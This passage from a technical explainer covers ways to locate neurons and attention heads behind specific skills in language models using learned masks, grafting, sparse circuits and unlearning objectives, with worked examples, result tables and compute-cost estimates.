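With a temperature T of 1, this gives the same gradient as the straight-through formula above. A lower temperature concentrates training on switches close to the threshold. Neither gradient is the true derivative of the loss, and the justification for both methods is that they work in practice.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) combines these methods. It samples its masks with random noise and uses the sum of σ(θ) as a smooth estimate of the mask's size. It also adds a loss term that pushes everything outside the mask towards random predictions. Adding this term encourages the chosen set to be necessary as well as sufficient, while the ordinary objective encourages only sufficiency.

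There is little evidence on which method is best. Gao and colleagues tried hard-concrete sampling for finding circuits and could not beat their step function with it. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared binary straight-through masks with continuous ones on features from sparse autoencoders, as part of a detector for unsafe text. The measure was the probability that an unsafe text gets a higher score than a safe one. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the two kinds of mask differed by at most 0.007. The binary masks were sparser, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model they did better by 0.046. In most of these runs, small trained adapters followed the mask and may have compensated for its faults, so the comparison doesn't establish which kind is better for neurons in a frozen model.

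### Fixing the number kept

The penalty weight λ controls the size of the mask only indirectly. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set the size directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They add a vector to a model's internal state at one of ten marked positions and ask the model to name the position or answer "none". Their mask selects attention heads in the middle layers, whose outputs they swap between runs with and without the added vector. The mask therefore marks heads to patch rather than heads to keep, but the same training would work for neurons.

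Now hard(θ) equals 1 only for the k heads with the highest scores, so a head can enter the set only by displacing another. All the parameters start very close to 0. The temperature falls from 1.0 to 0.1 during training, which sharpens the scores.

The researcher still has to choose k. Zou and colleagues trained masks of seven sizes from 1 to 64 heads and compared each with random heads from the same layers. They chose 32, the smallest size at which the learned mask clearly beat random selection in all three models, both for triggering reports of a position and for suppressing them. That is 2.8 to 4.2 percent of the heads, depending on the model. Fixing k makes it easy to compare skills or models at equal size, but a simple skill and a complicated one will get equally long lists.

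### Early masks and grafts

Cao and colleagues wanted a better probe, meaning a test of what information a model contains, rather than an explanation of how it performs a skill. The usual probe is a small network trained on the model's internal vectors, but if it succeeds, it may have learned the task by itself. They instead searched BERT, an older language model, for a subnetwork that could do the task with BERT's other weights set to zero. The version of the mask with one switch per neuron has 55,296 switches, including some in the attention layers.

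On dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words), the masked model scored 86.9 percent and the usual probe 76.7 percent. With random weights in place of BERT's, the masked model scored only 39.8 percent, so most of its success came from what BERT had learned. Along with the mask, the researchers trained a new output layer to turn BERT's vectors into grammatical labels. A mask for a modern language model doesn't need a new output layer, because the model already scores every possible next token.

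Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, used two copies of a model: the original and one fine-tuned on a task, which means trained further on examples of it. Their mask decides, weight by weight, which copy to use:

grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × original weights

Each entry of γ is 0 or 1. They started the mask with the weights that changed most in fine-tuning, then adjusted it with 100 steps of gradient descent. In RoBERTa-base, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01 percent of the total, preserved at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task they tested. On the film-review task SST-2, the graft scored 92.4 percent and the fully fine-tuned model scored 92.3. Tasks that involve comparing two sentences lost more accuracy, 3.4 points on average.

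Weights outside the mask return to their values from before fine-tuning, rather than to zero or an average, so the model keeps everything it had already learned, including how to read English. The mask then picks out what fine-tuning added. In one model fine-tuned on eight tasks together, the grafts for different tasks hardly overlapped, though similar tasks shared somewhat more.

A graft does not isolate everything the skill needs, because the 8,500 weights cannot classify reviews without the millions of original weights around them. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero, the model failed even when they kept 90 percent of its weights. Cao and colleagues did find masks that work with the other weights at zero, but they trained for much longer and also trained the output layer, so the failure in Panigrahi and colleagues' test may be partly due to its short search.

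Grafting works only if the model acquired the skill in fine-tuning and the change is concentrated in a few weights. Whether the change is concentrated depends on how the fine-tuning was done. Good sparse grafts existed in models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent, but not in those fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a very common training algorithm. Adding a small penalty on how far the weights moved brought them back. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may therefore find no sparse graft in it. A model learns arithmetic and grammar in its original training, so for these skills there is usually no earlier copy without the skill to graft onto.

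### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether keep-masks get smaller when the model is simpler. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to the rest of the network.

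They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to predict whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In a third, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or "+=" if it holds a string.

The mask has one switch for each node. A node is a neuron, a channel (one entry of a query, key or value vector in an attention head), or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Each switch applies at every token position and in every example. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit was less strict because it treated each position separately. A node that is switched off takes its average value over the training data.

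For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 86 percent would have this loss. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. The ratio held across a range of target losses.

The comparison counts edges, which are the non-zero weights between nodes in the circuit. In a dense model almost every possible connection is an edge, so part of the gap would appear even if both circuits had the same number of nodes. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

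The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by hand. It relies on an attention head, which compares a query at the current token with a key at each earlier token and copies values from the tokens that match.

1. The first feed-forward layer processes the token that opens the string. One of its neurons has a positive activation for both kinds of quotation mark, so it marks where the string began.
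2. A second neuron in that layer has a positive activation for a double quotation mark and a negative one for a single mark, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's signal as its value.
4. At the last token, the head's query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the score of the matching closing mark.

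The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes respond to the same thing throughout the training data, while others have additional uses.

Each circuit is, by construction, sufficient for its task when all other nodes are held at their average activations. To test whether the circuits are also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed. Together, the two results rule out the possibility that a circuit can do the task but the full model mostly does it another way.

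The circuit for the bracket task estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error in the intact model is much better evidence that the model works like the circuit than a low loss after ablation.

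Mean ablation is a fairly lenient standard. Resampling the excluded nodes from random pieces of code is stricter, and Gao and colleagues found it much harder to satisfy. They preferred mean ablation to patching between matched prompts because, in the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching would never reveal the nodes that carry the name.

They also made a first attempt to apply the results to a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

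### Choosing the settings

Training usually starts with every switch on, so that the model works normally and the gradients are informative. If the parameters start too high, the switches barely move, because the sigmoid is almost flat there. At θ = 10, its slope is 0.00005. Gao and colleagues start their parameters near 0.1, with a little random noise, and keep them between −1 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the surrogate gradient stays between 0.20 and 0.25 throughout this range, so a switch that has turned off can easily turn on again. Panigrahi and colleagues started with sigmoid outputs close to 0, where the curve is also flat, which may be one reason they needed a learning rate of 10 million.

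The penalty weight needs the most care. Cao and colleagues tried four values, and the table shows the masked model's score for each, in percent.

| Penalty weight | Parts of speech | Dependency parsing | Names of people and places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.4 | 86.9 | 87.9 |
| 5 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| 25 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 72.3 |
| 125 | 84.9 | 74.5 | 50.7 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 25 lowers the score by under 4 points on the two grammatical tasks but by almost 16 on recognising names, so using the same weight for every skill would give masks of very different quality. To see which layers each task uses, Cao and colleagues took the largest weight that kept the score within 10 percent of a fully fine-tuned model's. Going by the table, that is 25 for the grammatical tasks and 5 for names.

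Penalty weights from different papers are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues multiply theirs by the expected share of switches that are on, while Gao and colleagues multiply theirs by the number of nodes. With 55,296 switches, a weight of 1 on the share equals a penalty of about 0.00002 for each switch that is on. Gao and colleagues begin their search at 0.0001 per node.

A target loss is easier to interpret than a penalty on circuit size. After training, Gao and colleagues adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target. If 200 nodes give a loss of 0.10, which is below the target, and 100 nodes give 0.22, which is above it, they try 150 next, and so on. The final number sometimes differs considerably from the number at the end of training. They also rescale the circuit's output scores before measuring the loss, because pruned models are often over- or underconfident,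 though they are unsure whether the rescaling is justified.

Repeating the search for several target losses gives a curve of circuit size against loss. This curve is more informative than a single mask because it shows how many more neurons a slightly stricter target would need. The researcher should measure the intact model's loss before choosing targets. If that loss is already 0.20, the masked model would have to outperform the intact model to reach a target of 0.15.

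At every target loss, the masks Gao and colleagues learned were much smaller than the circuits they built by ranking nodes with gradient attribution. But they tuned the settings separately for each model and task, with 256 training runs each time, and the early runs were generally poor. A single run with settings tuned for another model or task may give a far larger mask than the skill needs.

### Signs of a bad mask

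The clearest failure is a mask that switches everything off. This can happen when the penalty is too strong at the start and turns neurons off before it's clear which ones matter. If a skill depends on several neurons in sequence, it is then hard to recover them, because turning on just one doesn't lower the loss. Cao and colleagues keep the penalty at zero for the first quarter of training, raise it steadily over the next half and then hold it constant. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when they used hard-concrete switches to train sparse models. They stopped it by setting a floor below which further sparsity was not rewarded.

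A mask can also have the opposite fault and keep neurons the skill doesn't need. Gao and colleagues found that their circuits usually contained a few nodes with almost no effect on the loss, and they removed these by hand before interpreting a circuit. Each interpretation took a researcher about a day. A simple way to find unneeded neurons is to switch off the kept neurons one at a time. Because two neurons may duplicate each other, the researcher should measure the loss again after each removal.

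Duplicates also make masks vary from run to run, because the penalty removes one of the pair and the random starting values may decide which. Training several masks with different random seeds reveals this variation. Two random lists of 200 neurons from RoBERTa-base would share about one neuron, so 50 in common would be strong evidence of a stable core. Neurons that appear in only some of the masks may have substitutes, or they may be leftovers that the skill doesn't need.

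Zou and colleagues report something close to such a check. They trained one mask to trigger reports and another to suppress them. In each model, the two masks shared 16 to 18 of their 32 heads, while two sets chosen at random from the same layers would share 5 to 8. About half of each mask's heads differ, which could be due to the different aims or to chance in training. Only repeated runs with the same aim would distinguish these explanations.

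## Training a mask that removes one skill and spares the rest

Suppose that a model's score on one skill depends on three neurons,

skill = G × min(1, A + B)

and that its score on everything else is simply G. All three have an activation of 1. A and B are duplicates, since either is enough for the skill, and G serves every task.

| Neurons zeroed | Skill | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
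| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 |

A keep-mask for this skill retains G and one duplicate, since the penalty removes the other. A remove-mask has to bring the skill to 0 and leave everything else at 1, which it can do only by switching off both A and B. A score ranks A and B equally. Both rank high if the score measures activity or prediction, and both get 0 if it multiplies activation by gradient, as in the earlier gradient example.

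The keep-mask therefore contains enough neurons to perform the skill, but disabling the skill requires zeroing the neurons in the remove-mask. Zeroing only the duplicate in the keep-mask would have no effect, because the other duplicate would still perform the skill.

When two neurons depend on each other, so that the skill is G × A × B, a keep-mask must include both A and B, but a remove-mask needs only one of them. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for the connections in a circuit. The smallest set that reproduces a behaviour contains one connection from each group of alternatives and every connection from each group that works only together. The reverse holds for the smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour. Either kind of mask can therefore miss some of the neurons involved.

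Real models rarely contain duplicates this tidy. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neuron sets that hold the same fact, and the model needs at least one of the two to be active. Each set may also hold other facts of its own, in which case removing both would do some damage elsewhere.

### Where the objective comes from

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, developed the objective that Elhelo and colleagues later adapted. They wanted to remove small groups of related facts from GPT-2 models, such as "A chart is a map". Each group had between 11 and 40 facts. The loss has four terms:

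L = 1.5 L_suppress + L_facts + L_text + λ L_size

The first three terms, L_suppress, L_facts and L_text, use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. L_suppress compares the masked model's predictions on the target facts with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so it is lowest when the masked model gives every word the same probability. L_facts compares the masked model with the intact one on other facts, and L_text does the same on WikiText-2. L_size is a smooth estimate of the share of the model that the mask removes, and its weight λ rises from 2 to 3 in the second half of training.

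They masked the upper half of GPT-2 Small, first with one switch per weight and then with one per neuron. They also counted inputs to the attention layers' matrices as neurons. The table shows the average rise in perplexity over seven groups of facts.

| Removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen weights | 1.4% | 590.9 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | 24.3 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
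| Chosen neurons | 4.7% | 715.9 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | 23.8 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| *Perplexity before removal* | – | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |

The weight masks suppressed the target facts and spared the rest, as intended. The neuron masks suppressed the target facts even more, but they harmed other facts more than masking random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause.

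They also trained a keep-style mask to find the weights that could express the target facts by themselves. Removing those weights raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts and by 84 on other facts, although the damage to other facts varied widely between runs. Removing the weights found by a remove-mask for the same facts raised perplexity by 378 on the target facts and by 2 on other facts. The weights that are enough to express a fact evidently include some that the model needs for many facts, like G in the example.

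A single remove-mask does not find all the units involved in recalling the target facts. Neuron masks trained on the same facts from different random starts shared 34 to 44 percent of their combined units, and weight masks shared only 3 to 4 percent. Removing the neurons in one mask raised perplexity on the target facts by 396 on average, while removing the union of three masks raised it by 2,743. Removing the union also did about four times as much damage to other facts.

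### The four losses, one at a time

Elhelo and colleagues made the target much narrower: one fact in one question format, for example the capital of France as an open question. Each mask uses straight-through switches, and the neurons and attention heads whose switches end at 0 are the selected set. The loss is

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + 10 L_size

The necessity loss is low when switching off the selected set makes the model lose the fact:

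L_nec = (p − τ)²

Here p is the masked model's probability for the first token of the right answer, and τ is the probability that guessing would give. This is 0 for open questions and blanks, 0.25 for multiple choice with four options, and 0.5 for true-or-false statements.

On a question with four options, a model that has forgotten the capital of France but can still handle multiple choice should pick Paris a quarter of the time. A target of 0 would reward a mask for other changes, such as making the model stop naming options or making it avoid the right one, which it can do reliably only if it still has the fact. For the formats with options, Elhelo and colleagues therefore add a second squared term that pushes the total probability of the wrong options towards 1 − τ. The table shows this for four cases with four options.

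| After ablation, the model | Right option | Wrong options | Loss with target 0 | Loss with both chance targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| still has the fact | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| guesses | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0 |
| avoids the right option | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| stops naming options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |

A target of 0 would give the two unwanted outcomes a lower loss than guessing. The chance-level targets instead give guessing the lowest loss, and a broken format has nearly as high a loss as a mask that has no effect.

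The sufficiency loss comes from patching the selected set's activations into a prompt with a placeholder such as "xx" in place of "France":

L_suff = (p_patched − p_intact)²

where p_patched is the probability of the right answer after patching and p_intact is the unmodified model's probability on the intact prompt. The placeholder is repeated until it takes up exactly as many tokens as the name, so every later token keeps its position. Training draws the placeholder at random from 16 strings, which prevents the mask from adapting to one of them.

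The necessity and sufficiency losses complement each other because each can find components that the other misses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that if either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce a behaviour, knocking out one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. A mask containing only A would therefore satisfy the sufficiency loss, and the necessity loss is needed to add B. If the behaviour requires both A and B, a mask containing only one of them would satisfy the necessity loss, and the sufficiency loss is needed to add the other.

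The specificity loss protects everything else. For ablation it is

L_spec = average over other facts of (p_masked − p_intact)² + sum over other formats of (p_masked − p_intact)²

The first part covers other facts in the same format, such as the capital of Peru asked as an open question. The second covers the same fact in other formats, such as a multiple-choice question whose answer is Paris. The comparison is with the intact model, so the formula penalizes the mask for improving another answer as well as for harming it. The formula averages over facts but sums over formats, so each additional format counts as much as all the other facts together.

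Two similar parts require that patching not restore the answer for other facts or in other formats. Without them, the mask could select neurons that only carry "this is about France". Those neurons would be sufficient for the open question, but also for every other question about France.

L_size is the share of neurons selected plus the share of heads selected. Keeping the two shares separate matters because neurons far outnumber heads and would dominate a joint count. With a weight of 10, selecting 1 percent of the neurons adds 0.1 to the loss, about as much as missing one of the probability targets by 0.32.

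All switches start at a sigmoid value of 0.5, where the gradient is largest. Training takes 2,500 steps with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 8 prompts. For each format, Elhelo and colleagues wrote ten versions of the prompt and dropped the three on which the model did worst. They trained on five of the remaining seven and tested on two. They also held back a quarter of the other facts for testing. They used only facts that the model already answered well in every format, so the results concern well-known facts.

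For each fact, they trained the masks for the different formats one after another and barred each mask from using anything an earlier one had selected. Dropping this rule made little difference, and the sets the masks selected still hardly overlapped.

### What the masks located

These masks produced the results given earlier for official languages in OLMo-2-7B. Performance dropped by 29 to 89 percent on the target and changed by at most 8 percent elsewhere. Patching gave 69 to 102 percent recovery, where a value above 100 percent means the patched model did slightly better than the intact one.

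The drops in accuracy vary partly because guessing is more likely to succeed when there are fewer options. A model that goes from always answering correctly to guessing at random loses 75 percent of its accuracy with four options but only 50 percent with two. Across models and facts, the smallest drops were typically in a two-option format that asks, for instance, which city is *not* the capital of France.

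The pattern also appeared in Gemma-2-27B, where Elhelo and colleagues raised the penalty weight to 100. Accuracy on the targeted skill fell by 10 to 93 percent, while accuracy on other skills changed by at most 2 percent. The one clear overlap was on official languages, where patching the neuron set for fill-in-the-blank sentences also recovered 45 percent of the lost accuracy on open questions. These two formats therefore probably share some of the neurons that carry the answer.

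These neuron masks are much cleaner than the ones in GPT-2 Small. The models here are far larger, each mask targets a single fact, and the measure is accuracy, which can stay the same even when probabilities shift. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

### Some formats are harder to separate

To compare formats, Elhelo and colleagues calculated an entanglement score for each fact and format:

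entanglement = [ (1 − target drop) + change on other facts + change in other formats ] / 3

The score uses accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Suppose ablation lowers accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions from 100 to 40 percent. The rescaled accuracy is then (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, so the target drop is 0.8. If the average change is 0.05 on other facts and 0.10 in other formats, the score is (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3 = 0.12. Perfect separation scores 0, while a mask that selects nothing scores 0.33 because it leaves all accuracies unchanged, including the target's.

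| Format | Average entanglement |
|---|---|
| Two-step question | 0.09 |
| Open question | 0.12 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.13 |
| Multiple choice, four options | 0.15 |
| Choosing the wrong answer from two options | 0.24 |
| True or false | 0.25 |

Formats in which the model judges options or statements average 0.21, and free-answer formats, in which it produces the answer, average 0.11. Most of the gap comes from the two formats with only two possible answers, which score not far below the 0.33 of an empty mask. Ordinary multiple choice scores close to the free-answer formats.

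One explanation is that judging an answer takes less knowledge of the fact than producing it. Elhelo and colleagues found support for this when they followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. In 48 percent of 1,031 cases, a fact the model could give in one format was not available in another format it had learned to handle, as it should have been if the model stored each fact once. Facts the model could already produce freely carried over to formats other than true-or-false in 40 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 percent for facts it could only recognise among options.

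A mask locates neurons that handle the question format as well as the skill. To find the neurons for arithmetic in general, a researcher should therefore train the mask with a loss that targets arithmetic questions in several formats and spares questions about other subjects in the same formats.

Researchers have found the same problem in unlearning methods that change a trained model's weights to make it forget something. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that the probability of the right answer falls by very different amounts in different formats. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning but far fewer on new questions about the same claims.

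### NeuMuter: neurons tied to memorised text

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, designed a remove-mask for a different purpose. Their method, NeuMuter, makes a model forget passages that it has memorised word for word, such as personal information that someone has asked a company to delete. It masks only feed-forward neurons, with the same hard-concrete switches that Cao and colleagues used. The loss is

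L = −(prediction loss on the passages) + 500 × (KL divergence on neighbour texts) + 5 × (expected share of neurons fully off)

The minus sign rewards the mask for making the passages harder to predict. Unlike the chance targets, this term can keep improving without limit. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 improves the term by another 4.6, even though the model had in practice already forgotten the token. Hou and colleagues therefore stop training once the model recalls the passages no better than text it was not trained on.

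The neighbour texts replace the specificity loss. BERT produces five of them for each passage by replacing its tokens one at a time. BERT was not trained on the passage, so the rewritten texts keep the grammar and general sense but lose the memorised details. Holding the model's predictions steady on these texts keeps neurons for grammar and common phrases out of the mask.

After training, Hou and colleagues add up the mask values from the lowest until they reach 5 percent of the total, then select the neurons with values below that cut-off. This gives about one feed-forward neuron in a hundred. The lowest values that make up 5 percent of the total must come from at least 5 percent of the neurons, so the selection can be this small only if nearly all the unselected neurons have a value of exactly 1, which makes the cut-off 1 and excludes them. They then multiply each selected neuron's activation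 by its mask value instead of zeroing it, so a neuron with a value of 0.3 keeps 30 percent of its activation.

In the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model, forgetting 32 passages of 200 tokens lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks by only 0.1 percent. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, perplexity on ordinary text was 18 after NeuMuter and 246 after zeroing neurons chosen by integrated gradients. This comparison does not show that masks are better than scores, because the neurons chosen by score were zeroed completely, without first filtering out general-purpose ones.

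A selected neuron may also matter very little. In the same model, the mask selected more neurons in the early layers, but applying it only in the first 10 layers lowered recall of the passages by 2 percent, compared with 55 percent when it was applied in the later layers. Counting selected neurons per layer can therefore mislead researchers about where a memory is.

### Choosing what to spare

The specificity loss protects only the tasks included in it, so the mask can remove anything else if doing so helps break the skill. Bayazit and colleagues showed how much this matters by training weight masks without one of the two protective terms. The table again shows increases in perplexity.

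| Loss | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 1.4% | 378 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Without other facts | 0.2% | 21,141 | 1,698 | 0.2 |
| Without ordinary text | 0.8% | 260 | 9.0 | 25.9 |

The mask in the second row removes the model's ability to complete any fact of this kind, including the target facts. Someone who checked only the target facts and WikiText-2 would think the mask was very successful, because it is seven times smaller, suppresses the target facts far more and leaves ordinary text alone.

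The same thing could happen with a skill such as multiplication. The table below is a thought experiment, and each row adds tasks to those spared in the rows above it.

| Also spared | What the mask can still remove |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | anything used for numbers or for short answers |
| Factual questions with short answers | anything used for numbers |
| Copying and comparing numbers | anything used for arithmetic |
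| Addition and subtraction | what multiplication does not share with them |
| Multiplication in word problems | only what serves multiplication written in digits |

The right row depends on the research question. A researcher who wants to know what sets multiplication apart from addition needs the fourth row, and one who wants everything specific to arithmetic needs the third.

The mask can select a neuron that the skill shares with a spared task, which set subtraction would exclude. This can happen if removing the neuron harms the skill more than the spared tasks, after each effect is multiplied by its weight in the loss. In a small test of neuron masks by Bayazit and colleagues, perplexity on other facts rose by 45 when they tripled the weight on suppression, and by 12 when they tripled the weight on sparing those facts.

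The most informative tasks to spare are those most similar to the target. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025), a review of how unlearning studies choose these close neighbours, reports that unlearning does the most damage to questions similar in form to the forgotten ones. For example, making a model forget when the historian Benedetto Varchi was born can affect its answer to when Donald Trump was born. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) found that examples typical of everything a model should retain preserve its general usefulness, but do less to separate the target from its close neighbours. A good spared set therefore needs both typical examples and close neighbours.

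Neighbour texts can also be too similar to the passages. When Hou and colleagues had BERT replace only 1 percent of the tokens, the two were almost identical. Training then pushed the mask to both change and preserve the model's predictions on nearly the same text, which made training unstable. Benchmark accuracy was about 1 percent lower than with full replacement.

Some skills may be too broad to remove without damaging most others. *SCALPEL* (2026) removed each of 24 abilities from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using small trained changes to the weights instead of a mask. Most removals had limited side effects, but removing dialogue or language generation seemed to damage too many other abilities. Nearly everything a language model does involves generating language, so a mask that removed this skill could be expected to leave few other tasks intact.

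## What each method costs to run

Training one remove-mask takes thousands of steps, while some scores need only one pass through the examples. The difference depends on the model, the texts and the number of skills, but a researcher can estimate it by counting passes.

### Counting passes

In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations per token. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about 2P operations per token to carry the gradient back through the layers and another 2P to calculate a gradient for every weight. Neuron scores and neuron masks leave the weights fixed, so neither requires the weight gradients. One forward and one backward pass then take about 4P operations per token, compared with 6P in ordinary training.

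This count fits published figures for LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* cites research in which LoRA used about 67 percent of the compute of full fine-tuning, which is the ratio of 4P to 6P. LoRA doesn't save more because the gradient still has to pass through the network to reach the early layers, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains. For the same reason, a mask with 1,000 switches spread over all the layers takes about as much compute per step as one with 600,000.

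The count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which grow with the length of the text. It also measures computation rather than running time, and the two can differ considerably.

### A worked example

Take a model with 9 billion parameters and 602,112 neurons, roughly the size of Gemma-2-9B. Scoring every neuron on 500 examples of 300 tokens takes one forward pass over 150,000 tokens:

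2 × (9 × 10^9) × 150,000 = 2.7 × 10^15 operations

For a remove-mask, take the settings of Elhelo and colleagues, 2,500 steps with 8 prompts per batch. Assume that a prompt has 50 tokens and that each step runs eight batches forward and backward to cover the necessity, sufficiency and specificity losses. The total is

4 × (9 × 10^9) × 2,500 × 8 × 50 × 8 = 2.9 × 10^17 operations

or about 107 times the cost of scoring. The two assumptions matter. If every format in the specificity loss needs its own batch, the number of batches per step could reach 14 and the ratio about 190. With 300-token prompts, like those in the scoring example, the ratio would be about 640.

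The table gives compute estimates for the other methods on the same model, in units of 2.7 × 10^15 operations. The estimates use the 500 long examples for activation scores, unless marked otherwise, and the 50-token prompts for learned masks.

| Method | Passes for one skill | Estimated cost | Memory beyond the model | Each further skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation, correlation, LAPE, MathNeuro | 1 forward | 1 | running sums | 1 forward pass over its examples |
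| RACE | 1 forward, plus projections | up to 1.6 | running sums | the same again |
| Activation × gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2 | intermediate values for a batch | the same again |
| RelP with matched prompts | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | intermediate values for a batch | the same again |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 10 forward, 10 backward | 20 | intermediate values for a batch | the same again |
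| Keep-mask, one batch per step | 20,000 prompts, forward and backward | 13 | intermediate values and switches | a new mask |
| Remove-mask, eight batches per step | 160,000 prompts, forward and backward | 107 | intermediate values and switches | a new mask |
| Accuracy score with five soft prompts | at least 480,000 short examples, forward and backward | about 1,000 | intermediate values and prompts | five new prompts |
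| Zeroing each neuron separately | 602,112 forward | 602,112 | almost none | the same again |

Researchers use the other methods because the one in the last row is so slow. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), patching k components on n examples takes a number of forward passes proportional to n × k. Choosing neurons greedily, by repeatedly removing the one whose removal does the most damage, is slower still. Picking k out of N attention heads this way takes N × k evaluations, according to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). For 100 neurons in the 9-billion-parameter model, that would be 60 million evaluations. In *Query Circuits* (2025), testing the connections in GPT-2 Large one by one took about five hours for a single prompt, while gradient scoring took less than ten seconds.

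A score that takes little compute can also find many of the neurons identified by a compute-intensive search. Feucht and colleagues had linked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to addition by training a search for the relevant directions in the model's activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compared those neurons with a ranking that takes one forward and one backward pass. The top 40 neurons for each task included 17 of the 28 for addition, 20 of 26 for questions about hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. However, more than half of the top 40 for addition were not on the earlier list, so the ranking works better as a shortlist than as a final list.

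### Memory

The 9-billion-parameter model takes 18 GB at two bytes per parameter. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. Keeping just the gate, the W_up term and their product for every neuron takes about 3.6 MB per token, or 8.7 GB for a batch of eight 300-token texts. Attention and the logits for a large vocabulary add more. Recomputing the values during the backward pass saves most of this memory but adds roughly one more forward pass.

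The switches of a neuron mask take almost no memory. Each switch needs 16 bytes for its parameter, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam stores, which comes to about 10 MB for 602,112 neurons. A mask over all 9 billion weights would need 144 GB, and training it would also require the second half of the backward pass.

Methods that calculate gradients for the weights need similar resources. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) compared a gradient score with Wanda, the forward-only score behind MathNeuro, on Qwen2.5-3B. The gradient score took 585 seconds and 13.8 GB, while Wanda took 12 seconds and 7.4 GB. The gradient score therefore took nearly fifty times as long, but the operation count implies only a threefold difference, so most of the gap probably comes from the implementation or the amount of text. Neuron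 gradients should take less time and memory than weight gradients.

### From one skill to many

Much of the computation for an activation score can be reused for the next skill. A researcher needs to run the model on the reference set only once, even when using it to filter for many skills. With LAPE, adding a language requires counting activations only on that language, because the counts for the others stay the same. If the new skill is just a new label for the same examples, such as "uses a metaphor" instead of "is positive", the researcher can reuse saved activations without running the model again.

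Gradients are less reusable. They depend on the performance measure, so a new measure requires a new backward pass even on old examples. A mask has to be trained from scratch. By the estimates above, scoring the 9-billion-parameter model for 100 skills and one reference set takes about as much compute as training a single remove-mask.

The work of Elhelo and colleagues shows how quickly masks add up. They trained one for every combination of fact and question format. For Gemma-2-9B, three sets of facts had six formats each and two had five:

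(38 + 32 + 33) × 6 + (51 + 25) × 5 = 998 masks

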